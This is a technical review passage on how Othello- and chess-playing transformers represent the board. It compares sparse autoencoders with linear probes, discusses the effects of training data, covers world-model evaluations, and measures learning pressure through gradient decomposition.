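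Newer autoencoder designs still perform worse than linear probes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a design with nested dictionaries and found no significant difference from four others on the board-game scores. Cao and colleagues later compared eight designs at similar sparsity, with about 180 to 260 active features per position. The designs' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, while a linear probe at the same depth classified 99.4% of squares correctly. The highest coverage was about 0.5, or about 0.75 after correcting for the ceiling. Five of the eight autoencoders came from the 2024 study, so the comparison only partly tested newer designs.

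### Tracing a flip through dictionary features

Autoencoder features can also help explain a network's computations. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues trained a smaller Othello model with six blocks and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They left out dropout because it encourages redundancy. They then trained a separate dictionary on the output of every attention layer and every MLP, so that each feature describes part of the output of a single attention layer or MLP.

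Since the residual stream is the sum of these outputs, they could split a later feature's activation into contributions from earlier ones. Before its ReLU, an attention feature *Y* at move *i* has the value

$$a_{Y,i} \approx b_Y + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; e_Y^{\top}\, W_O^h\, W_V^h \sum_k f_{k,j}\, d_k$$

Here *A* is the attention weight from move *i* to move *j*, *e_Y* is the feature's row in the encoder, and *k* runs over all the features that earlier parts wrote at move *j*. Each term belongs to one head, one earlier move and one earlier feature, so the largest terms indicate where the activation came from. An MLP's nonlinear activation function can be written as *z* times a gate σ(*z*). He et al. kept the gate at its actual value, which makes the rest of the computation a weighted sum.

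In one of their examples, White plays D3 at move 6, Black plays C4 at move 7, and White plays B5 at move 8, which traps C4 on the diagonal and flips it. (The paper's column numbers start at 0 and are converted here to this report's coordinates.) L1M379 means feature 379 of the MLP dictionary in block 1, and L2A474 feature 474 of the attention dictionary in block 2.

1. In block 0, three attention features at move 8 represent the discs just played on D3, C4 and B5. He and colleagues infer from the heads involved that these features also encode who played each disc.
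2. The MLP in block 1 combines them and activates L1M379, which represents C4 and D5 as "mine".
3. In block 2, L2A474 combines information from three moves. L1M379 supplies C4 and D5 at move 8. A feature at move 6 supplies D3, which was White's then too, so it stays "mine". A feature at move 7 supplies C3, D4 and E5, which were "mine" for Black and become "theirs" for White.

Head 5 carries the information from White's two moves, and head 2 carries it from Black's. The same split between even and odd distances lets a head keep labels or reverse them.

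He and colleagues describe the second step as an AND gate, but the evidence is incomplete. Large contributions from three discs do not prove that all three are necessary, and holding the gate fixed leaves out how removing one would change the effect of the others. Removing the features one at a time would be a better test. In the third step, the three main contributors supply only a small part of L2A474's activation, although most of the other contributors have the same or a similar meaning.

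He et al. also checked their MLP method against removing inputs directly, using 180 features. Of the inputs that either method ranked in its top five, an average of 68% were in both top fives. About three quarters of the entries in each dictionary never activated, which they attribute to a sparsity penalty that may have been too weak.

### Which features appear at which depth

In this six-block model, many features in block 0 respond to the latest move, sometimes together with the direction in which it flips a disc. Features in blocks 1 to 4 often describe the board. In block 5, many attention features mark empty squares and many MLP features mark legal moves. He et al. say that their dictionaries contain every type of feature that probing had found. This claim is compatible with the result of 9 out of 180, because finding one example of each type is much easier than finding a feature for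 every square.

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) mapped where on the board autoencoder features best detected a square's contents in an eight-block model. Across ten random seeds, these squares were mainly corners and edges after block 0, and central squares and edges after blocks 1 and 3. Du and colleagues suggest that the model learns the shape of the board first and later tracks the centre, where discs flip often. The maps are weak evidence for this because they include features with an AUROC as low as 0.7 and do not show whether those features respond to flips.

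Du and colleagues also report features, mostly after blocks 1 to 3, for stable discs, which cannot flip for the rest of the game. The highest scores, about 0.95, are for corners, and the other high-scoring squares are all on the edges. A corner disc is stable as soon as a player places it, so any feature that detects an occupied corner also detects a stable disc. A feature for stability itself would be surprising in a model trained on random games, where stability has no strategic value. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may combine simpler facts about corners and edges, and that they vary between seeds.

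Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied depth more systematically in a six-block model of Othello on a 6-by-6 board. Zhang trained autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions instead of rebuilding its activations. Zhang also trained transcoders, which replace an MLP with a sparse dictionary that computes the MLP's output from its input. For each feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree to predict the feature's activity from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game. The table shows the percentage of features whose trees had F1 scores above each threshold.

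| Block | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8 | 50 | 58.1 | 85 |
| 1 | 28.2 | 61 | 16.7 | 76 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 64 | 10.4 | 68 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 64 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 59 | 4.1 | 58 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 43 | 1.8 | 71 |

Zhang concludes that features become harder to interpret with depth. The share of features with nearly perfect rules falls with each block, but the share at the 0.90 threshold does not decline steadily. Many later features may follow a rule with some exceptions, though Zhang notes that the trees for the last block are often too deep for a person to understand.

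The dictionaries barely change the model's accuracy on legal moves. Zhang argues from this that the features without clear rules must reflect the model itself and not a flaw in training. This does not quite follow, because a dictionary trained only to preserve predictions could use a different code that leads to the same moves.

### Are single squares the right units?

The missing square detectors could mean that the method failed, or that Othello-GPT's own features do not represent single squares. Some autoencoder features respond to larger arrangements. One feature in the 9-out-of-180 test was most active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and L2A474 covers six squares. Othello-GPT also has neurons that respond to whole brackets. By the last few blocks, the network may need such combinations more than individual squares, which would explain why autoencoders found more square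 detectors in the middle blocks.

However, the sparsity penalty would favour entries that combine squares even if the network stored every square separately. Suppose each square adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, the vector depends on the square's label, and vectors for different squares are perpendicular. A dictionary of single squares needs 192 entries, one for each square and label. Exactly 64 of them are active on every board, so the total penalty is 64λ.

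If the squares are grouped into 32 pairs, each pair has nine possible combinations of labels, so the dictionary needs 288 entries. Only 32 are active at once, each with a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to about 45λ. Groups of five squares need about 3,000 entries and lower the penalty to about 29λ. All three dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training should favor the groups of five, which fit in a dictionary with 8,192 entries. A penalty closer to a count, as in *p*-annealing, favors grouping even more.

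Most features of language are absent from most texts, which suits sparse autoencoders better than an Othello board, where all 64 squares always have a state to encode.

Adding the probe direction for one square changes the predicted moves as the rules require, which is direct evidence that the network also uses information about single squares. Singh and colleagues found that after they removed a square's two probe directions, a new linear probe could not recover anything about the square's contents. Any linear feature that carries this information must therefore overlap with those directions.

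Dictionary features have so far been less effective than probes for editing a square. Zhang switched off nine transcoder features in block 4 that were related to an opponent's disc on one square. The probability of a move that is legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, but the probability of the moves that require the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. This result comes from one position, so the comparison with the thousands of probe edits is weak.

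The first explanation looks more likely for the middle blocks: the network represents and uses individual squares, and the penalty favors autoencoders that merge them. The second is more plausible in the later blocks, where the network is already computing legal moves. A direct test would be to train autoencoders on artificial activations made by adding known vectors for single squares, like those Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg used as a control for their tensor product probe. If the autoencoders still learned combinations of squares, finding such combinations in Othello-GPT would be little evidence about how the network itself represents the board.

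## Random games versus championship games as training data

Li and colleagues trained one model on championship games between skilled human players and another on random games. The championship model predicts illegal moves far more often, and probes recover the board state from it less accurately. One explanation is that strong players avoid many legal moves, so their games show less of what the rules allow. But the championship model also had far fewer games to learn from.

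### The two datasets

The human games come from two online archives, with 7,605 and 132,921 games. Li and colleagues combined them and randomly chose 80% of the 140,526 games, about 112,000, for training. They also generated 20 million random games for training, roughly 178 times as many, and almost 3.8 million more for validation.

They say they made the random games by "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree". A leaf is a finished game, so this would make all complete games equally likely. Nanda and colleagues instead describe a procedure that picks each move uniformly from the legal ones. The two procedures give different results. Let *L*(*h*) be the number of complete games that begin with the move list *h*, and *N*(*h*) the number of legal moves after it. The probability of the next move *m* is then

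$$P_{\text{leaf}}(m \mid h) = \frac{L(hm)}{L(h)}, \qquad P_{\text{move}}(m \mid h) = \frac{1}{N(h)}$$

Suppose a player has two legal moves, the first leading to 2 possible complete games and the second to 8. Leaf sampling would pick the second move 80% of the time, and move-by-move sampling would pick it half the time.

Li and colleagues almost certainly generated the synthetic games by choosing each move at random from the legal ones, rather than by sampling from the leaves of the game tree. Leaf sampling would require counting the games below each position, which is impractical in a tree of around 10^58 games. It should also have led the model to give legal moves unequal probabilities, because training pushes predictions towards the frequencies in the data. In Nanda's first experiments, however, the model trained on the synthetic games gave the legal moves in a position almost identical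 log-probabilities, around −2, compared with about −11 for illegal moves.

### How far apart the models are

The table gives the error rates for both models and for a network with random weights. Each probe figure is the lowest error rate found at any depth, with each square labelled black, white or empty.

| Error rate (%) | Random weights | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top move illegal | 93.29 | 5.17 | 0.01 |
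| Linear probe | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The championship model's top prediction is illegal about once in 19 moves. Li and colleagues appear to have tested each model on the kind of game it was trained on, so the championship model made these errors in human games.

After block 0, the nonlinear probes do almost equally well on the two models, mislabelling 12.8% of squares for the championship model and 11.3% for the synthetic one. The synthetic model's errors then fall until block 6, while the championship model's stop falling after block 3, at about six wrong squares per board. Block 0 can already record which squares each player has played on, so the championship model seems to be weaker mainly at later computing which discs have flipped.

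The model could have learned the right rules and still choose illegal moves. In a forum discussion, one commenter suggested that it had learned the wrong rules because some legal moves are very rare in championship games. Another pointed out that a network can also apply the right rules to a wrongly reconstructed board, which fits the probe results better. A bracket around one disc depends on three squares. If the model had each square wrong 9.4% of the time, independently, at least one of the three would be wrong in about 26% of cases. The model's top choice is illegal much less often than this, perhaps because most positions offer several legal moves and the model can pick a clear one. The rarity of some legal moves would also more naturally explain why a model overlooks them than why it chooses illegal ones.

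### Do equal boards get equal continuations?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues tested the two models from their output probabilities alone. They checked whether a model accepts the same continuations after move lists that lead to the same board, and different continuations after move lists that lead to different boards. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

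The compression test uses two move lists that reach the same board, such as C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations of the first list from the model, each running to the end of the game, and checked whether the model also accepted them after the second list. The pair failed if the model rejected even one move.

The distinction test uses two different boards with the same number of moves played. Looking one move ahead may not be enough to tell them apart. For example, White has the same three legal replies whether Black opens with C5 or D6, but the continuation C6, D6 is legal only after C5, because D6 is already occupied on the other board.

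Call the boards *q*₁ and *q*₂ and the lists that lead to them *s*₁ and *s*₂. Let *T* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal on *q*₁ but not on *q*₂, and *M* the set of shortest ones that the model accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. Write *A*(*s*) for all the continuations the model accepts after *s*, and *W*(*q*) for all the legal ones from *q*. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap (A(s_1) \setminus A(s_2))|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap (W(q_1) \setminus W(q_2))|}{|M|}$$

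Recall is the share of the boards' real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The sets of differences are too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues estimated both scores from samples. The table gives averages over 1,000 samples of each test.

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
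| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model scores close to perfect on all three measures. The championship model almost never passes the compression test, but the test is stricter for it than for the synthetic model. Testing a pair on 30 continuations of about 50 moves involves about 1,500 checks, so a model that crossed the 1% threshold in only one check in 1,000 would still fail about 78% of pairs. The synthetic model rarely comes near the threshold, since it assigns legal moves far more than 1% and illegal ones far less. A model of human play assigns weak moves a wide range of small probabilities, so slight differences between two move lists can push some of them across the threshold.

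The distinction test has a similar problem. A model that imitates human players well should give a legal but bad move less than 1% probability, which the test counts as rejecting it. The boards also come from random games, which favours the synthetic model. Low scores therefore show that the moves the championship model accepts differ from the legal moves, but not how much of the board the model represents.

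In a second experiment, which does not use the threshold, Vafa and colleagues let each model play whole games using its top choices, but sometimes replaced a choice with another legal move. These "detours" were either random legal moves or adversarial ones, where the replacement was the legal move the model ranked lowest. The table gives the percentage of games in which every move was legal.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Championship, random | Championship, adversarial | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, adversarial |
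|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 55% of 60-move games contain none. If all of those games stayed legal, only about a quarter to a third of the games with a detour stayed legal. The model's preference for good moves cannot explain the illegal moves, because it had to produce only one legal move in each position.

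The championship model's 100% score without detours may cover very few different games, because a model that always plays its top choice from the same starting point plays the same game every time. At the 5.17% error rate that Li and colleagues measured, only about 4% of full-length games would be free of illegal choices if errors were independent. The model therefore seems reliable when it follows its own top choices from the start and much less reliable elsewhere.

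### Number, variety and goal

Human and random games differ in number, in the positions they contain, and in what a model must predict. Strong players reach only some of the possible positions and choose only some of the legal moves.

The third difference changes what an ideal model would predict. For human games, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives each move the probability that a human would play it in that position. Terrible legal moves then get almost no probability, as illegal moves do. A model might therefore leave legal moves out of its predictions, but this doesn't explain why it would choose illegal ones. The move that humans play most often is always legal, so a perfect imitator would never have an illegal top choice. The championship model's top choice is illegal 5.17% of the time because it has not fully learned to predict human moves.

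Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, instead attribute the gap to variety, or how much of the space of possible states the training games cover. An experiment by Vafa and colleagues on taxi routes in Manhattan gives this some support. They trained models on 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million approximately shortest routes, or 91 million random walks. Distinction recall was 0.20, 0.24 and 1.00, respectively. Using ten times as many efficient routes and a larger network barely changed recall, while switching to random walks and tripling the number again raised it substantially. But random walks also changed the goal, since the model no longer had to predict efficient turns.

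*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) proposes that the human Othello dataset was too small. It tests a larger dataset by training a model on 16 million human games of chess, for which billions of games are available.

### Comparing equal numbers of games

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on random and championship Othello games, using datasets of different sizes. With 20,000 training games, every model predicted illegal moves less often when trained on championship games than on random ones, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found.

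Yuan and Søgaard's result counts against the idea that random games always lead to fewer illegal predictions, but it does not show that models learn the rules better from human games. They appear to have tested each model on the kind of game it had trained on. Skilled players often repeat the same openings and good replies, so a model could do well on their games with a narrower knowledge of the rules.

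The weak model from the early sparse autoencoder test is evidence that size matters. It trained on almost six times as many games as the championship model, all of them random, yet its error rate of about 5% is close to the championship model's. The match could be a coincidence, but training on random games does not guarantee an error rate near 0.01%.

Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", mapping a model's features to the board without fitting the mapping on labelled pairs. They state this figure in the abstract and introduction, but their table of alignment results compares the models with one another, not with the board. Similarity between models is weaker evidence that they represent the board than results from probes or edits, because the models could share an incomplete representation or the same shortcuts.

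The closest controlled comparison is in chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 12-block transformers on either 500,000 random games or 500,000 high-quality games, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. When each model was tested on the kind of game it was trained on, 94.65% to 96.71% of its predicted moves were legal. The range rose to 99.75% to 99.98% for models trained on 10 million random games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish, or 16 million human games. The number of games affected this score much more than their quality did.

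Balogh and Jelasity then started each model from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games and had it play against different opponents. One opponent played random legal moves, and another played the legal moves that the model ranked highest. The table gives the percentage of games in which the model played an illegal move. In the last two rows, the games started with random moves instead of one of these openings.

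| Training games | Random opponent | Model's own moves |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4 | 41.9 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3 | 51.3 |
| 10 million random | 67.3 | 17.2 |
| 16 million human | 10.7 | 28.7 |
| 16 million human, after 20 random moves | 24.4 | 20.3 |
| 16 million human, after 60 random moves | 49.5 | 35.1 |

Variety in the training games matters, because against a random opponent, the model trained on human games failed nearly five times as often after 60 random moves as after a familiar opening. An opponent that chose moves to provoke an illegal reply succeeded in about 39% of games after familiar openings and 86% after 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model seemed sound only because its predictions kept games close to those in its training data.

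But the model trained on random games was not more robust. Even from familiar openings, it failed in 67% of games against a random opponent and 97% against the hostile one. A model that plays well may checkmate a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer moves in which to go wrong. The last two rows also have no counterpart for the random-game models, and the larger datasets differ in size. The experiment supports the view that dataset size matters, but it does not show which kind of game would produce the better model if both were tested the same way.

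Balogh and Jelasity also used the same games to train some models to spread their probability over all legal moves instead of predicting the move the player chose. This should have removed the penalty for giving probability to bad but legal moves. But the model trained this way on 16 million human games failed against a random opponent 91.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the one trained to predict the next move. Many models trained on all legal moves broke down once a game went beyond 150 moves, the longest in their training data, so their final failure rates reflect both this problem and how well they know the rules.

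### Does strong play require the whole board?

Nanda wrote in his first write-up that the model trained to play well seemed to have a much worse world model. In the comments, a reader suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing its weights, and adding new layers that learn to play well. The final network would then contain an accurate representation of the board. Someone replied that the new layers might not use that representation if simpler rules of thumb worked better.

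A second commenter argued that in the limit, a network trained to win should ignore any part of the board that does not affect its best move. The commenter imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move, where an optimal player would learn only to press the button. On this view, the championship model's inaccurate board representation could be a sign of better play rather than incomplete learning.

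A third commenter objected that real networks stop training long before they reach such a limit. Many different networks can also carry out the same strategy, including some that represent the full board and some that don't, and the limit does not determine which one training produces. The second commenter partly agreed and expected most systems outside simple problems like Othello to keep much of their information about the world. They still thought that small, specialized systems would discard it.

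The argument is sound for an optimal player, but it doesn't explain the championship model. Li and colleagues trained that model to imitate human moves and never rewarded it for winning. Human players look at the whole board, so predicting their choices should require more information about it than predicting legal moves does. This fits the model's saliency maps, in which many squares that do not affect legality score high. A network that picks an illegal move once in 19 turns is also far from optimal, and it more likely failed to learn the full board than learned to do without it.

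Balogh and Jelasity trained some chess models to predict moves and, through a linear probe, the board at the same time. This barely changed how often the models made illegal moves. Against a random opponent, the failure rate fell from 10.7% to 7.5% for the model trained on 16 million human games and rose from 67.3% to 69.9% for the model trained on 10 million random games.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the directions in which the move loss and the board loss would change the last block's output. The directions were almost perpendicular, so they infer that the board read by the probe has little causal effect on the moves. However, this result covers only the last block. In Othello-GPT, editing the board there also fails to change the predictions, although editing it in the middle blocks does change them.

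### The missing comparison

For Othello, the published models cover only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effects of positions and goals:

| Positions come from | Predict a skilled player's move | Predict a random legal move |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | championship model | missing |
| Random games | missing | synthetic model |

Researchers could stop human games at various points and train a model to predict a randomly chosen legal move from each position. They could train another model on positions reached by random play, with a strong Othello program choosing the next move. These two models and the two trained on ordinary human and random games would all need the same number of examples, and each would need testing on both human and random games. Linear probes that classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's would compare the models' board representations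 more cleanly than the black-or-white probes that Li and colleagues used.

A simpler first experiment would train Othello-GPT on 112,000 random games and compare it with the championship model. If both made about as many illegal predictions on their own kind of game, the smaller number of games would be enough to explain the original gap in legality. Testing each model on the other's kind of game would then show whether a model still learns the rules more generally from random games.

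## Why next-move training produces a board, and what it neglects

Othello-GPT is trained only to predict the next move, yet linear probes can read nearly every square of the board from its activations. Many of those squares do not affect which moves are legal next. A network could ignore them and still make the best possible prediction, so the loss on that one prediction cannot explain why Othello-GPT represents them.

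### Two boards with the same legal moves

Suppose a game opens C5, C6. Black can then play E3 or F4, and either move flips the white disc on E4. The two resulting boards differ only in the location of Black's newest disc. On both, Black also holds C5, D4, E4 and E5, and White holds C6 and D5.

| | After C5, C6, E3 | After C5, C6, F4 |
|---|---|---|
| E3 | Black | empty |
| F4 | empty | Black |
| Legal for White | B5, C4, D3, F3, F5 | B5, C4, D3, F3, F5 |
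| Legal for Black if White plays F3 | C7, D6, F4, G3 | C7, D6, E3, F2 |

White has the same five moves on both boards because each relies on discs that the boards share. C4 traps C5 against C6, and the other four moves trap C5, D4, E4 or E5 against D5. An ideal predictor would give each move a probability of 1/5 on either board. The difference between the boards matters for Black's reply. After White plays F3, Black can trap that disc by playing G3 on the first board, where Black has a disc on E3, and by playing F2 on the second, where Black has a disc on F4.

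A disc's colour can also be temporarily irrelevant. After C5, C6, C7, White can play B5, B7, C4, D3, E6 or F5, and these moves would be the same if the disc on C7 were white instead of black. But if White then plays C4, the move flips only D4, whereas it would also flip C5 and C6 if C7 were white.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied a simpler case of the same problem by training a transformer on sequences of bit triples, each consisting of two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. The first bit of a triple doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor needs it to get the third right. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between an ideal predictor's states (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (*R*² = 0.31).

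This match appeared only in the combined activations from all layers. Just before its output, a network can merge states that lead to the same prediction, because no later computation uses the distinction. The error of the nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT similarly rises after the last block.

### Three sources of learning pressure

The theory behind that experiment describes what an ideal predictor of the whole sequence must track, but it does not explain how training on one prediction at a time leads a network to track it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) looks for an explanation in the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight.

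The loss for a game is the sum of the losses on all its moves. Take the residual stream at move *i* after some block, and call it *x_i*. Training can shape what the network writes there in three ways:

- **Direct learning.** The information in *x_i* helps to predict the move that comes next.
- **Pre-caching.** Attention heads at later moves read *x_i*, so the losses on later predictions also favour writing useful information there.
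- **Circuit sharing.** The network uses the same weights at every move, so a computation it learns because it helps elsewhere also runs at move *i*.

To separate them, Rofin and colleagues calculate each gradient twice, once normally (∇) and once with *x_i* held constant, which blocks every path through it ($\tilde\nabla$). If *L_j* is the loss on the prediction made after move *j*, then

$$g_{\text{direct}} = \nabla L_i - \tilde\nabla L_i, \qquad g_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla L_j - \tilde\nabla L_j\big), \qquad g_{\text{shared}} = \sum_j \tilde\nabla L_j$$

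Direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing add up to the full gradient. For the disc on C7, direct learning contributes nothing helpful after the third move, because the disc's colour does not affect White's options. Pre-caching can contribute, because the prediction after C4 depends on that colour. Circuit sharing can too, because the same weights compute disc colours in positions where those colours affect the next move.

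Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the idea of pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They contrasted it with "breadcrumbs", the possibility that whatever helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. Their test is myopic training, which stops the loss at one position from changing what the network computes at earlier positions, though attention heads at later positions can still read the earlier activations.

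In one task built to require pre-caching, a network read random numbers and sometimes had to output a sum of sines of the previous ten. When the task required the sum 30% of the time, the normalized loss was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, not far below the 1.26 for always answering zero. Myopic training raised the loss much less in small language models, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis, though pre-caching became more important in larger models.

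Rofin and colleagues also block circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the early part of a sequence and another for the rest. They tested this restriction and myopic training on a toy task in which a network must find the token that most often follows "A". Networks with ordinary or separate weights solved it 99% to 100% of the time, while myopic networks solved it 76% of the time. The solution takes two attention steps, and the first is useless until a later position performs the second.

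### Useful and useless squares

For Othello, Rofin and colleagues trained a model with six blocks, four heads per block and a 256-dimensional residual stream on 5.12 million random games. Their vocabulary includes a token for a pass, which the original vocabulary lacks. They call an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. C7 is useless in the example above.

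Linear probes decoded useful squares more accurately than useless ones after every block, and the gap grew with depth. Difficulty could explain part of the gap, since the two groups may differ in how often their discs flip. But its growth is easier to explain if the later blocks mainly serve to predict the next move.

The researchers then measured where the encoding of each square came from. They trained the model once, fitted a probe direction *w* for each square, and repeated the training with the same random seed and the same order of games. At each step of the second run, they calculated how far each part of the gradient reduced the mismatch with the finished model:

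$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot x_i(\theta) - w \cdot x_i(\theta^*)\big)^2$$

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ* for the final ones. Summing these effects over training gives each part's influence, which is positive if that part pushed the encoding towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of influence | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
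| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Total | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning helps only the useful squares, as expected. Useless squares get a little help from pre-caching and about three and a half times as much from circuit sharing, going by the midpoints of the intervals. The model seems to represent useless squares mainly because it learned to track squares in general.

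Pre-caching may matter more than these figures suggest. A myopic version of the Othello model trained less stably, never performed as well, and its board representation was much less readable. The figures count every path that avoids *x_i* as "sharing", even though some of those paths are pre-caching at other moves, while myopic training removes pre-caching at every move. That should be especially harmful in Othello, where heads appear to work out a disc's colour partly from the colours encoded at earlier moves.

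The measurements cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and the results for individual squares were noisy. All the measurements come from a single run, so the confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs.

### Testing what a model learns from a few examples

A network might encode a square but make little use of it when learning something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with an "inductive-bias probe". They trained the whole model further on a small new task and examined how it generalized, rather than reading its activations as the word "probe" might suggest.

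For Othello, each task assigns every board a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled move lists and recorded its predictions for other lists, then repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. A model that generalizes by board should give two lists the same label whenever they lead to the same board. For lists that lead to different boards, its labels should agree no more often than chance. With φ(*x*) for the board that list *x* leads to and *m_D*(*x*) for the label predicted after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, the two scores are

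$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \ne \varphi(x')\big)$$

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In randomly chosen games, two move lists that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could score well just by checking whether the moves match. To prevent this, they picked one common board after ten moves and used the 210 move orders that lead to it, along with the beginnings of those sequences.

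The study tested a 12-block transformer and four other kinds of network, each trained on 20 million games. The transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time. The table compares networks pretrained to predict moves with networks that started the new tasks from random weights. The last two columns split the pretrained networks' D-IB by whether the two boards have the same legal moves.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
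|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Training the transformer to predict moves did not make it better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models do not use the board as their basis for learning new tasks.

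The D-IB score is a harsh standard for this claim. Its labels are assigned at random, so any two different boards get unrelated labels, even if they differ by one disc. A network with a perfect linear code for the board would give similar boards similar labels after only 100 examples, which would lower its score. The scores also depend heavily on the number of examples. With 500 instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose to 0.853, but its R-IB fell to 0.578.

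The R-IB score is harder to dismiss because a model that relied only on the board would always give identical boards the same label, and the transformer fell well short of that.

### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models generalize by legal moves instead of by board. All five networks were worse at telling two boards apart when both had the same legal moves, as the boards after the sequences C5, C6, E3 and C5, C6, F4 do. The transformer scored 0.458 on such pairs and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves.

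The model only tends to merge boards with the same legal moves. If it merged them completely, their score would be near zero. This tendency explains almost none of the low overall score. Leaving out every pair with the same legal moves raises the transformer's D-IB only from 0.624 to 0.625, because such pairs make up at most about 1% of the total. Most of the pairs that the model failed to separate had different legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, so the researchers would need to compare pairs that differ on the same number of squares to rule this out.

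In a related test, they fine-tuned models trained on 1 million games to output the full board. The predicted board was often wrong in places but still had the same legal moves as the true board. Some of these matches would happen by chance, since an error on a square like C7 doesn't affect which moves are legal. Placing the same number of errors on random discs would show how many matches to expect by chance.

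One possible explanation for the tendency, based on the influence measurements by Rofin and colleagues, is that direct learning strengthens the representation of only those squares that affect the next move. However, the two studies use different criteria for which board differences matter. After C5, C6, E3, the disc on E3 is useful by the flip test, because turning it white would make B6 and E6 legal. Yet moving the disc to F4 leaves the legal moves unchanged. A network could therefore encode every useful square well and still tend to group these two boards together.

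### New tasks that depend on the board

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three less arbitrary tasks: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs on the edges. The table gives the transformer's accuracy.

| Task | Untrained (%) | Trained on moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More discs | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5 | 96.5 |
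| Edges | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Training on moves improved accuracy in all 15 combinations of network and task. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the models do not use the board on new tasks, though they could be using features that do not amount to a full board.

The paper presents these tasks as evidence that its scores predict how well a model transfers what it has learned. It combines the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reports correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, omitting their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives similar magnitudes, but all three are negative, so networks with better ratios tended to do worse on the new tasks. One outlier, the untrained RNN, accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the figures do not support the claim that a higher score means better transfer.

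### A reply about planetary orbits

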